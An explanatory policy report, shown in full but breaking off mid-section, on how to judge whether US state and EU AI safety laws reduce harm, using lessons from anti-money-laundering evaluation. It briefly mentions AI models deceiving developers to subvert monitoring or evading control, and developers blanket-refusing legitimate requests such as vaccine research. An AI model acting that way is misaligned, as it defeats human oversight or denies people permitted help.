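# How to Tell Whether AI Safety Compliance Regimes Reduce Harm

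## Compliance, outcomes and the AI safety laws now in force

An AI safety compliance regime is a set of rules, reports, checks and penalties that a government uses to make AI companies prevent harm. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted one since 2024, and each has rules for frontier developers, the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what they do when they find them.

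An AI safety law works if it reduces harm, but most of the early evidence will concern paperwork, because companies and agencies create those records routinely. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules have had the same problem for decades. They require banks to help detect and block criminal money, and they have cost a great deal while leaving little evidence about results.

### From a published framework to a prevented harm

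Evaluators sort evidence by how directly it measures harm. Process measures show whether companies took the required steps, such as publishing a framework. Output measures count what the regime produces, such as reports filed or fines imposed. Outcome measures count the harm itself or events close to it.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the earliest of the state laws, requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Suppose a developer does all this with a framework that promises to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add a filter against such requests once a model scores above a threshold. The example is invented, but the statute lists both thresholds and mitigations as topics for a framework.

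Publishing a safety document does not reduce harm if the document only records what the company's staff already did, or if it promises very little. California allows such documents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that a company could lawfully announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

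Next, the developer tests the model against a threshold it chose itself. A high threshold lets every model pass with a clean record. A weak test has the same effect, because poor questions may not reveal that a model could help someone build a weapon.

If the model crosses the threshold and the developer switches on the filter, the company has complied in full. The filter may still miss a user who breaks one suspicious question into ten innocent-looking ones. Or it may block the user, who may then move to a model whose developer the law doesn't cover, which evaluators call displacement. It may also be that nobody with both the intent and the laboratory to make a weapon asked the model for help that year, in which case the filter prevented nothing, however good it was.

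The outputs include a transparency report, in which the developer summarises its assessment, and other summaries it sends to the state. These reduce harm only if somebody acts on them. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute, writing about California's AI laws, says this would involve regulators ordering more testing or mitigation where a disclosure calls for it, and taking enforcement action over serious failures. SB 53's section on incidents, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review, pass on and summarise reports, but does not let the office order a fix.

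Process measures can also make a developer look less safe than it is. A developer that publishes late but has a working filter scores worse on them than one that publishes on time but has a broken filter.

### The counterfactual

Even a good count of harm does not settle whether a law reduced it. For that an evaluator needs the counterfactual: what would have happened without the regime. Write H₁ for the harm that occurs in a given period with the rules in force, and H₀ for the harm that would have occurred in the same period without them. The effect of the rules is

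H₀ − H₁

and only H₁ is open to observation. The evaluator has to estimate H₀.

A simple comparison of incidents before and after a law doesn't show the law's effect, as two invented examples illustrate. In the first, incidents rise from 40 in the year before the law to 60 in the year after, but people also use AI systems twice as much in the second year. If nothing else changed, about 80 incidents would have been likely without the law, so it prevented roughly 20. In the second example, incidents fall from 40 to 30, but the law has no effect because developers were about to install better filters for commercial reasons and would have reached 30 anyway.

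In the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), now the state's frontier AI law, legislators noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice voluntarily. The number of frameworks online in 2027 will therefore be weak evidence of what legislation achieved. Legislation can contribute only by changing what developers do when they would otherwise have published nothing or too little, and by making voluntary promises harder to break.

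*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, relies on that binding effect. It defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules, partly because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a developer can drop a commitment by rewriting its framework, though all three laws require a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. An evaluator would therefore want to know whether developers have weakened their commitments less often, or less far, than they would have with no duty to explain themselves. This is hard to establish, but it does concern the law's effect.

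### What the laws require as of December 2026

Only some of these duties apply yet. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a guide to state AI laws by the policy group Center Forward. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the central duties in Illinois's law don't apply until a year later.

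| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
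| State's summary of incidents | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, the first by 1 January 2029 |

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of the company's own internal use. Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally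 every three months.

Much turns on the words "catastrophic risk", which the three laws define almost identically. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
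- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Much serious harm falls outside this wording. Ten thousand small frauds do not together count as one incident. A cyberattack that a criminal plans and supervises, using a model as a tool, is also excluded, even if it causes billions in damage.

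The definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" is narrower still. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so the theft of a frontier model's weights does not count if nobody is hurt. Only the fourth category can apply before any harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the restriction to actual harm among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The restriction is a large loss for evaluators because it excludes many near misses that could have led to a disaster.

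The public will see even less. California's yearly summary will contain anonymised, aggregated information and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The reports behind it are exempt from the state's public records law. A summary that lists no incidents could reflect good safeguards, missed events or events that fell just short of the definition of an incident.

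New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stronger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments were meant to align the act with California's SB 53. The critics of SB 53 quoted above had preferred the original RAISE Act because it required reasonable safety protocols. The amended text instead requires a detailed description of protocols. However, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a dedicated enforcement unit was announced on 17 November and that large developers must join a register by 1 January.

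Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the first in the country to require yearly independent audits, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). California's legislators had removed a similar provision, due to start in 2030, from SB 53. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the company "substantially complied", on any material deviations and on its internal controls. The audit therefore covers process. An auditor could examine whether a safeguard works if the company's framework promises that it does, but none of the required reporting items calls for a test.

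The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the models secure. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

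An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for listed "high-risk" systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but it left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

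A voluntary code of practice explains how a provider can meet the EU duties and, like the state laws, centres on a written framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one of the code's commitments, which requires a provider to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to describe the assignment in its framework. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. An inspector can verify every item on such a checklist without learning whether the people assigned these responsibilities ever stopped a dangerous release.

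Some would judge these laws by more than the harm they prevent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. That is a fair account of a disclosure law, and an evaluator can also check whether the evidence led to better decisions, since disclosure prevents harm only if it changes a decision by a developer, a customer or a government.

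### Why anti-money-laundering control is a useful comparison

AML rules also turn private firms into gatekeepers. A bank must check who its customers are, monitor their transactions and send the authorities a suspicious activity report when a payment may involve crime. A frontier developer must assess its models, manage the risks it finds and report incidents. In both cases the state depends on firms for most of its information, and those firms bear the consequences of finding problems in their own business.

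Harm is hard to detect in both money laundering and AI safety. Successful laundering looks like ordinary commerce and produces no complaint from a victim. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model has good reason to keep quiet, and a model that deceives its developer is hard to catch. A low count of detected cases may therefore mean little harm or poor detection.

People who evade controls also adapt to them. Money launderers break up deposits and change banks when controls tighten, and people who misuse AI reword their requests or switch models. A safeguard that passed its last test can fail a month later because someone has studied it and found a way around it.

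Penalties attach mostly to procedural failures. Regulators commonly fine a bank for a deficient control programme or missing reports without having to show that a particular crime resulted. New York has assigned its frontier AI law to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. The law penalises a large developer for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making misleading statements, not reporting incidents or breaking its own framework. Illinois also penalises failure to commission an audit. Neither state's list of violations includes causing a catastrophe, although both leave liability under other laws intact. The penalty for breaking the framework comes closest to addressing safety, but the company writes that framework. A firm that responds sensibly to these penalties will invest first in being able to prove that it followed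 its procedures.

Anti-money-laundering (AML) control is also useful to an evaluator because its overseers have already had to distinguish compliance from results. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, now rates countries on whether their systems achieve results as well as on whether they have the right laws.

### Where the comparison breaks down

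Anti-money-laundering rules cover thousands of firms in nearly every country, while the state AI laws reach only a handful of companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three statutes together already amount to a national standard, since developers will run the same models everywhere. An evaluator therefore has too few firms for most statistics and almost no comparable developer outside the rules. The overlap between the laws also changes the counterfactual for each one. When the Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, the same companies will already owe one to California and New York, so Illinois can mainly add its audit. The small number of companies does let an evaluator examine each one in depth, which no bank supervisor can do.

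AI also changes faster than banking, where a transfer in 2026 is much the same as one in 2016. A frontier model may have a successor within months. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks only once a year, and the state's technology department must reconsider annually which models and developers the law should cover. A change in harm from one year to the next will combine any effect of the rules with the effects of new model abilities and new users.

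AI developers also differ from banks because they make the product that may cause harm, whereas dirty money comes to a bank from outside. In loss-of-control cases, the model itself is the adversary. Drug makers and chemical plants are closer parallels in that they too make the potentially harmful product, and their regulators can often test it directly.

The most serious difference is that the disasters the state laws were written to prevent have no past frequency from which to calculate H₀. These include a weapon built with a model's expert help, or a model that escapes control and kills dozens of people. Money laundering happens every day, so even a poor estimate of its volume is based on real events. The count of these disasters could be zero both before and after a law, whether or not the law made them less likely.

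## What is known about whether anti-money-laundering rules work

The United States began building its AML system in 1970, and almost every country now has one that follows FATF standards. Researchers still don't know whether the rules have reduced laundering or the crimes behind it, because nobody has a reliable measure of either. They do know that the systems cost a great deal and that governments recover very little criminal money. They also have decent evidence that bank records and reports help investigators.

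### What the rules are meant to achieve

Criminals launder money to disguise where it came from, so they can spend or invest it openly. Anti-money laundering (AML) covers efforts to stop them from using the financial system to do this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Money Laundering*, an overview for US legislators.

Banks do most of the work that anti-money-laundering rules require. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made them keep records of customers' accounts and report every cash transaction above $10,000. Later laws added internal controls, suspicious activity reports and checks on customers' identities. *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap's study of the US regime for the Wharton School, describes how Congress expanded the system to deal with whatever seemed most urgent at the time. In the 1980s that was drugs, and the FATF was founded in 1989 in response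 to the drug trade. After the attacks of September 2001 it was terrorism, and banks accepted customer checks they had long resisted. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments relied on the same bank controls to enforce sanctions against oligarchs.

Anti-money-laundering rules serve different purposes, which need different measures. An evaluator might judge a campaign against drug money by how much drug money it intercepts. That measure is useless for terrorist financing, where the sums can be small and the money may be legal until somebody spends it on an attack.

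Officials don't agree on the purpose of the rules either. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, drew on interviews and surveys across the European Union. Some officials said the goal was to reduce laundering, while others said it was to confiscate criminal assets or fight tax evasion. Others named complying with the FATF's recommendations or putting EU directives into national law, which a country can achieve by adopting the right rules even if crime doesn't fall.

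### Pol's calculation

The harshest well-known verdict comes from Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, whose subtitle asks whether AML is the world's least effective policy experiment. The economics blog post Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the central figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. That gives two ratios:

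money recovered ÷ criminal funds = $3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1 percent

compliance cost ÷ money recovered = $300 billion ÷ $3 billion = 100

The $3 trillion estimate is based on another estimate. Pol cites a 2011 study by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, whose central estimate put criminal proceeds at 3.6 percent of world output, and the World Bank's figure for world output in 2017, roughly $81 trillion. Multiplying the two gives $2.9 trillion. The paper's references on money recovered include the forfeiture accounts of the US Treasury and Justice Department and a 2016 Europol report on confiscation in Europe. These figures are much firmer, since governments count the money they take. The references on costs include surveys of financial firms by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both of which sell compliance products.

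The denominator is therefore the weakest part of the first ratio. The table shows the recovery rate recalculated for several totals, and also for recoveries of $10 billion, more than three times Pol's figure.

| Assumed criminal funds per year | Rate if authorities recover $3 billion | Rate if they recover $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 1 percent | 3.3 percent |
| $1.6 trillion (2 percent of 2017 world output) | 0.19 percent | 0.6 percent |
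| $3 trillion (Pol) | 0.1 percent | 0.33 percent |
| $4 trillion (5 percent of 2017 world output) | 0.07 percent | 0.25 percent |

The top row deliberately uses an unrealistically low figure for criminal proceeds. It counts only the $300 billion in a UN estimate for the United States, reported by the Congressional Research Service, as if criminals everywhere else earned nothing. Even then, governments recover only 1 to 3 percent. Other published rates are also low. Judge and Kashyap report 0.2 percent from the UN and 1.1 percent from Europol, and Compliance Week, a trade publication, gives 2 percent for organised-crime assets in Europe.

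So governments recover very little whichever estimate of the total is used, but any comparison of recovery rates over time depends on getting the total right. The rate in the $1.6 trillion row is two and a half times the rate in the $4 trillion row, although the authorities recover the same amount in both. If a government announced that it had doubled its recovery rate, an evaluator could not tell whether its police had improved or its statisticians had lowered their estimate of the total.

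The amount recovered also depends on whether one counts seizures or forfeitures. EU countries seized about €8.2 billion in criminal assets in 2020 and 2021 combined, according to OCCRP's *Europol*, a news report from an investigative journalism network. That averages about €4 billion a year, more than Pol's figure for the whole world. But a seizure is provisional, and the government keeps the money, through forfeiture, only if a court later agrees. For example, US tax investigators reported $7.7 billion in seizures over three years in cases linked to bank reports, but only $225 million in forfeitures.

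The cost ratio doesn't depend on the $3 trillion at all. It depends on what counts as an AML cost, and here the published figures vary widely:

- LexisNexis put worldwide spending on financial-crime compliance at $214 billion in 2020 and $274 billion in 2022, as Judge and Kashyap report.
- ACAMS, the trade body for AML specialists, gives $200 billion a year.
- The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that considers the rules wasteful, puts the US cost at only $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year.

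Banks would do some of this work without the rules, because they need to know who their borrowers are and want to catch fraud. Only the extra spending is a cost of the rules, and compliance departments rarely separate it from the rest. Ferwerda also points out that firms answering a survey have a reason to overstate the burden. If the extra cost were $200 billion and recoveries were $10 billion, the ratio of cost to recoveries would fall from 100 to 20. That would still be a terrible return if the only purpose were to recover money.

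Pol acknowledges that the data are poorly validated and the findings are not definitive, but people who repeat the 0.1 percent figure tend to leave that out.

### What seizures leave out

A more basic objection is that recovered money may be the wrong thing to measure. In one hypothetical country, criminals launder $3 trillion and the police recover 0.1 percent of it. In another, the rules deter nearly everyone, so criminals launder only $100 billion, and the police recover 3 percent. Both countries recover $3 billion. A system that deterred all laundering would recover nothing, and Pol's first ratio would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. Judge and Kashyap make this argument in general terms and conclude that the capture rate is at best a partial measure.

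Rules can also hurt criminals without confiscating their money. If banks ask awkward questions, criminals have to pay professionals to hide their funds, which makes crime less profitable. Moneyness (2023), a blog about money and payments, calls this an AML tax and argues that any fair accounting should include it. If all $3 trillion needed laundering, each extra percentage point that launderers charged would cost other criminals $30 billion a year, ten times what governments recover. An evaluator also wouldn't need to know the total amount laundered to tell whether the price had risen.

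*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), the most comprehensive recent review, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. The rules may still keep the price higher than it would otherwise be. Launderers don't publish their fees, and the globalisation of finance has given them more methods, which could have offset any increase. But there is very little evidence that deterrence is the rules' main benefit.

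The evidence that AML helps investigators is better, and Nazzari and Reuter accept it. According to a summary of the review in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, US studies show that reports from banks and casinos often support cases against drug traffickers and human smugglers by adding details or corroborating what the police already have. Judge and Kashyap describe a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, of more than 5,000 staff at six law enforcement agencies. At all six, most respondents had used the reports to start or assist new investigations between 2015 and 2018. At the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority, more than 83 percent of the investigations recommended for prosecution over three years had a main suspect who appeared in a related report.

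That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because banks must report every large cash transaction, so many people who handle a lot of cash will appear in the files whether or not a report led anyone to them. An evaluator would want to know how many cases would have failed, or never begun, without the reports. The survey has a similar weakness, because investigators get the reports free and have no reason to weigh their usefulness against what banks spend producing them. Still, the evidence from the two sources is consistent, and it concerns a benefit that Pol's ratios leave out, since they give no credit for a conviction that recovers no money.

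Judge and Kashyap's claim that there is "no doubt" the regime makes a difference in deterring crime is stronger than their evidence supports. That evidence covers investigations, recovered assets and the enforcement of sanctions, none of which shows that anyone decided against committing a crime. Nazzari and Reuter's more cautious reading of deterrence is better.

### No baseline for laundering or for most of the harms

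Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, argue that researchers can't measure laundering directly. No credible estimate exists of the total amount laundered, either worldwide or in any one country. There are also no credible estimates for most of the serious harms that anti-money-laundering rules are supposed to prevent, such as drug trafficking or terrorism. Without a starting level to compare with, evaluators can't test the rules by looking for a reduction in laundering or in most of these harms.

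The estimate that laundering equals 2 to 5 percent of world output doesn't show whether the rules work. Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), described it as a consensus range in 1998, and it has been widely quoted since. The European Commission states that laundering cannot be measured like legitimate business, then gives the range in euros in the same passage. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a review of Oliver Bullough's book on laundering in the IMF's magazine, treats the figure as a sign that criminal finance has grown along with the world economy. That argument is circular, because multiplying a fixed percentage by a growing economy gives more laundering every year, even if the rules are working well.

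The evidence that laundering causes harm is no stronger. Ferwerda listed 25 effects that researchers have attributed to laundering, from distorted investment and unfair competition to more terrorism, and found empirical support for hardly any of them. Some authors cited one another in place of evidence, and a few claims had no traceable source. Researchers haven't settled whether laundering helps or hurts economic growth, since it also brings banks profits and makes credit easier to get.

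Leaks and amnesties give researchers partial information about what anti-money-laundering controls miss. In 2016 a German newspaper obtained the Panama Papers, more than 11 million documents from a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies. The leak led to investigations in more than 80 jurisdictions and the recovery of at least $1.36 billion in back taxes and penalties. More than 100,000 American taxpayers disclosed secret offshore accounts under US amnesty programmes that began in 2009, and paid over $11 billion. Judge and Kashyap use both cases as evidence of how much the ordinary controls had missed. Neither is a random sample, so an evaluator can't scale them up to a national total, but they give a minimum for the amount that went undetected.

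Cryptocurrency is another possible source of evidence because many transactions leave a public record. Nershi (2025) used cryptocurrency data in *How strong are international standards in practice?* because gaps in the evidence had left the effects of AML standards poorly understood.

Criminals' behaviour can also show that a rule has had some effect. *The effect of anti-money laundering policies*, a study of laundering networks, reports that the networks used foreigners and corporate structures significantly more after the EU announced a new directive in 2015. If the directive caused this, launderers took the rules seriously enough to change their methods. The change may have raised their costs or only made them harder to catch. The study doesn't establish which, since launderers could change their methods and still launder more, less or the same amount.

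Data are missing, and few people have tried to evaluate the rules. Levi and colleagues found minimal effort to assess how well any AML intervention achieves its goals. Ferwerda found that cost-benefit analysis, which is standard in almost every other field of policy, is extremely rare in this one. One reason may be that people who question the cost of fighting terrorism and serious crime risk seeming not to care about either.

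### Why the fines keep coming

Supervisors can check whether a bank has followed its procedures, but they can't observe laundering. According to the Florence School of Banking and Finance, a training and research centre, enforcement concentrates on penalising firms for non-compliance because there is no reliable data on laundering or the crimes behind it.

Regulators have fined virtually every large American and West European bank for money-laundering violations, often for billions of dollars, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's summary of Nazzari and Reuter's review. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paid $4.3 billion. Many of these cases involved the board of directors, so they are hard to blame on careless junior staff. Regulators had expected banks to guard their reputations, but studies suggest that investors hardly mind large fines and that a bank's share price either doesn't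 change or rises.

A long list of fines could mean that supervisors are good at catching offenders or that fines don't change what banks do. The second explanation seems more likely, because the fines keep recurring and because a bank's own staff are supposed to turn away launderers, who can be very profitable customers. Leaked documents also support this explanation. In 2020, reporters obtained more than 2,500 files from the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The files showed meaningful weaknesses in the controls of five of the largest global banks.

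Researchers disagree about whether the rules' shortcomings come from poor implementation or from their design. Nazzari and Reuter put much of the blame on implementation: banks broke the rules, regulators supervised them badly, and the countries that pushed hardest for the system failed to apply parts of it at home. The United States, for example, left out lawyers and real estate professionals. Pol calls the habit of blaming banks a "convenient fiction" and suspects that the design is at fault, so that perfect compliance would change little. The dispute matters because governments should enforce the rules harder if implementation is the problem, but replace them if the design is. Settling it would require comparing the amount of laundering under strict and lax enforcement, and nobody has the estimates needed to do that.

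Judge and Kashyap describe a partial test in the United States. Each bank's main regulator also supervises its AML controls, while the tax authority supervises money transmitters and similar businesses much less closely. Banks invest more in AML and seem to comply better, so closer supervision probably improves compliance. Whether it reduces laundering is less clear, because criminals whom banks turn away can take their money to the less supervised businesses.

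### Customers and countries that lose services

A bank that fears a fine can protect itself by refusing a whole class of customers. It loses some income, but it no longer has to work out which of them are criminals. Most of the harm falls on the people it drops, and surveys of compliance budgets don't measure it.

The side effects of anti-money-laundering rules are worst in poor countries. Financial institutions commonly cut ties with certain countries to reduce risk, and people there then struggle to get financial services. South Sudan, which can't meet the FATF's recommendations, has had trouble raising international finance and has received less development aid, according to Global Anticorruption Blog. Identity checks can also keep individuals from getting financial services. Ferwerda gives the example of mobile-phone banking in Africa, which people without identity documents may be unable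 to use.

Judge and Kashyap describe a trilemma between effective anti-money-laundering rules, civil liberties and financial inclusion. Stricter checks exclude more people from the financial system, and a government that wants to include them without weakening the checks will probably need to collect more information about everyone. They add that the US system performs so far below its potential that it could improve considerably before facing these tradeoffs.

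Researchers can measure some of the wider economic effects of AML rules. Because the FATF assesses countries at different times, *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) could compare countries already assessed with those still waiting. Stronger AML policies reduced trade between countries by 4 percent on average, though by much less where trading partners had similar rules. They also raised foreign direct investment by 8 percent, so the effects on the legitimate economy were mixed. The study has a comparison group and a measured outcome, which evaluations of AML usually lack. However, it measures trade and investment, which customs offices and central banks record, rather than crime.

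### Ferwerda's attempt to add it all up

Ferwerda made one of the few attempts at a full cost-benefit analysis. His team asked ministries, supervisors, police forces and banks in all 27 EU countries for their figures. So few could answer that he had to combine the partial data into a hypothetical country of 10 million people with US price levels.

| Item | Best estimate per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
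| Banks and other reporting firms | €22.1 million | One Dutch study |
| Supervision | €14.3 million | Nine countries, ranging from €0.3 million to €112.2 million |
| Unit that receives banks' reports | €2.9 million | Eleven countries |
| Prisons | €2.1 million | Ireland |
| Police, prosecutors and courts | €1.8 million | Mostly extrapolated from Hungary |
| Ministry staff | €0.9 million | Three countries |
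| **Total cost** | **€44.1 million** | |
| Confiscated proceeds (benefit) | €0.47 million | Three countries |

Costs are about 93 times the amount of money confiscated. This is close to Pol's ratio of 100, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. Ferwerda warns that the numbers are for illustration only, and several depend on a single country's answer.

His method for the last row is more useful than the figure itself. He tried to exclude money that governments would have confiscated without any laundering law. In the three countries that supplied data, most laundering convictions were of criminals who had laundered their own money, which a court could have confiscated on the basis of the original crime. He therefore counted only the share of convictions in which someone had laundered money for another person.

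He could not estimate a longer list of benefits: fines paid by launderers, less laundering, fewer underlying crimes, less damage to the economy and less risk to banks. On the cost side, he left out lost privacy and delays for ordinary customers. So the analysis can't show that AML is a waste of money. A government must still decide whether to spend €44 million when confiscation covers about 1 percent of that and the size of the other benefits is unknown.

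Judge and Kashyap compare the US system with two alternatives instead of calculating a total. They consider it obviously better than having no AML rules, but far short of what a better-designed system could achieve. The first judgement may well be right, but it rests mainly on the help the rules give investigators and leaves out costs. The system could do some good and still cost more than it is worth, and nobody has the data to rule that out.

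### Mistakes an AI regime could avoid at the start

The founders of anti-money-laundering rules could have recorded conditions before the rules began, but regulators can't do that now. Some AI regulators still have time to record a baseline. The Illinois framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, which leaves all of 2027 to record incidents and safeguard test results at the companies concerned. California's law has been in force since January 2026, so it is largely too late for a clean baseline there. The state can still save what developers and outside testers recorded in 2025, before the records are lost or the measurement methods change.

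Costs are also easiest to track if records begin in the first year. A useful record would separate the cost of work a developer does because of the law from the cost of safety testing it would have done anyway. Asking firms to reconstruct the difference ten years later would produce the same kind of numbers as the AML surveys. Regulators would need to check a sample, since developers, like banks, have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

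US law also restricts what agencies can disclose about when and how they use anti-money-laundering reports, and Judge and Kashyap say this makes any estimate of the system's benefits more speculative. California has already exempted its AI incident reports from public records requests. There are good reasons for confidentiality, but a state could still give independent researchers secure access to the reports and require the office that receives them to log what it did with each one, even if it did nothing.

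Developers under pressure may copy the banks that dropped whole groups of customers. A company could refuse all detailed questions about viruses, including those from people working on vaccines, or withdraw a model from countries where users are hard to check. Its misuse figures would improve, but they would not show the harm to the people it turned away. Incident counts alone would not distinguish this from careful blocking, so regulators can also ask for counts of wrongly refused requests and closed accounts.

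The scope of the rules also needs regular review. Congress set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash in 1970 and has never changed it. Inflation has made that a far smaller sum, so banks now report many transactions that would have been too small to report in 1970. The AI laws' thresholds for computing power and revenue are fixed too, and will need a yearly review like the one in California's law.

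## How countries are rated on anti-money-laundering effectiveness

Nobody can measure how much money criminals launder, so FATF assessors examine whether a country's authorities use their anti-money-laundering rules and whether the results fit the risks the country faces. The assessors are officials from other countries, and the process is called a mutual evaluation. They give each country 40 grades for technical compliance, one for each of the FATF's Recommendations, which mostly concern laws and powers. They also give 11 grades for effectiveness, based on what the country achieves with those laws. Many countries have excellent laws but mediocre effectiveness.

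### Why the FATF began to grade results

For years, FATF assessors mainly checked whether countries had passed the required laws. FATF's guide *Mutual Evaluations* says they began rating effectiveness too because experience had shown that having laws wasn't enough. If a country can get the top rating by passing a statute, the rating gives it no reason to pay for investigators to enforce the statute.

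The older system did try to measure effectiveness, using a 2004 methodology, the manual that assessors follow. According to the Charity & Security Network, the campaign group Global Witness criticised this approach in June 2012. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), an American Bar Foundation study of the country assessments, argued that nobody can properly assess a regime without explicit objectives. The FATF's February 2013 methodology set out 11 objectives, called immediate outcomes. When announcing it, the FATF promised that future assessments would determine how well countries fight money laundering and terrorist financing.

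The FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026), the table of grades from the newest evaluations, includes the current list of outcomes. The wording below is condensed. The FATF doesn't sort the outcomes into process, output and outcome measures, so the classification in the last column is a judgement based on their wording.

| | What the country should achieve | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
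| 1 | Authorities understand the risks and coordinate their response | Process |
| 2 | Cooperation with other countries delivers information and evidence | Output |
| 3 | Supervisors oversee banks and cryptocurrency firms, which take preventive steps and report suspicions | Process and output |
| 4 | The same for non-financial businesses, such as lawyers and estate agents | Process and output |
| 5 | Criminals cannot misuse companies and trusts, and authorities can find out who owns them | Outcome and process |
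| 6 | Authorities use financial intelligence in their investigations | Process |
| 7 | Authorities investigate and prosecute launderers, and courts punish them | Output |
| 8 | Authorities confiscate the proceeds of crime | Output |
| 9 | Authorities investigate and prosecute people who finance terrorism, and courts punish them | Output |
| 10 | Terrorists cannot raise, move or use funds | Outcome |
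| 11 | People who spread weapons of mass destruction cannot raise, move or use funds | Outcome |

### Grading confiscation, step by step

An evaluation takes up to 18 months. The country first submits its laws, and the assessors spend about four months checking them against the 40 Recommendations. Two of these deal directly with confiscation. Recommendation 4 covers the power to seize and confiscate criminal property at home, and Recommendation 38 covers doing so at another country's request. The assessors then decide what to concentrate on during their visit, based on the country's risks, the size and type of its financial sector and the state of its institutions.

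During the visit the country has to prove that its system works. Under the 2013 methodology, the assessors worked through four questions about confiscation:

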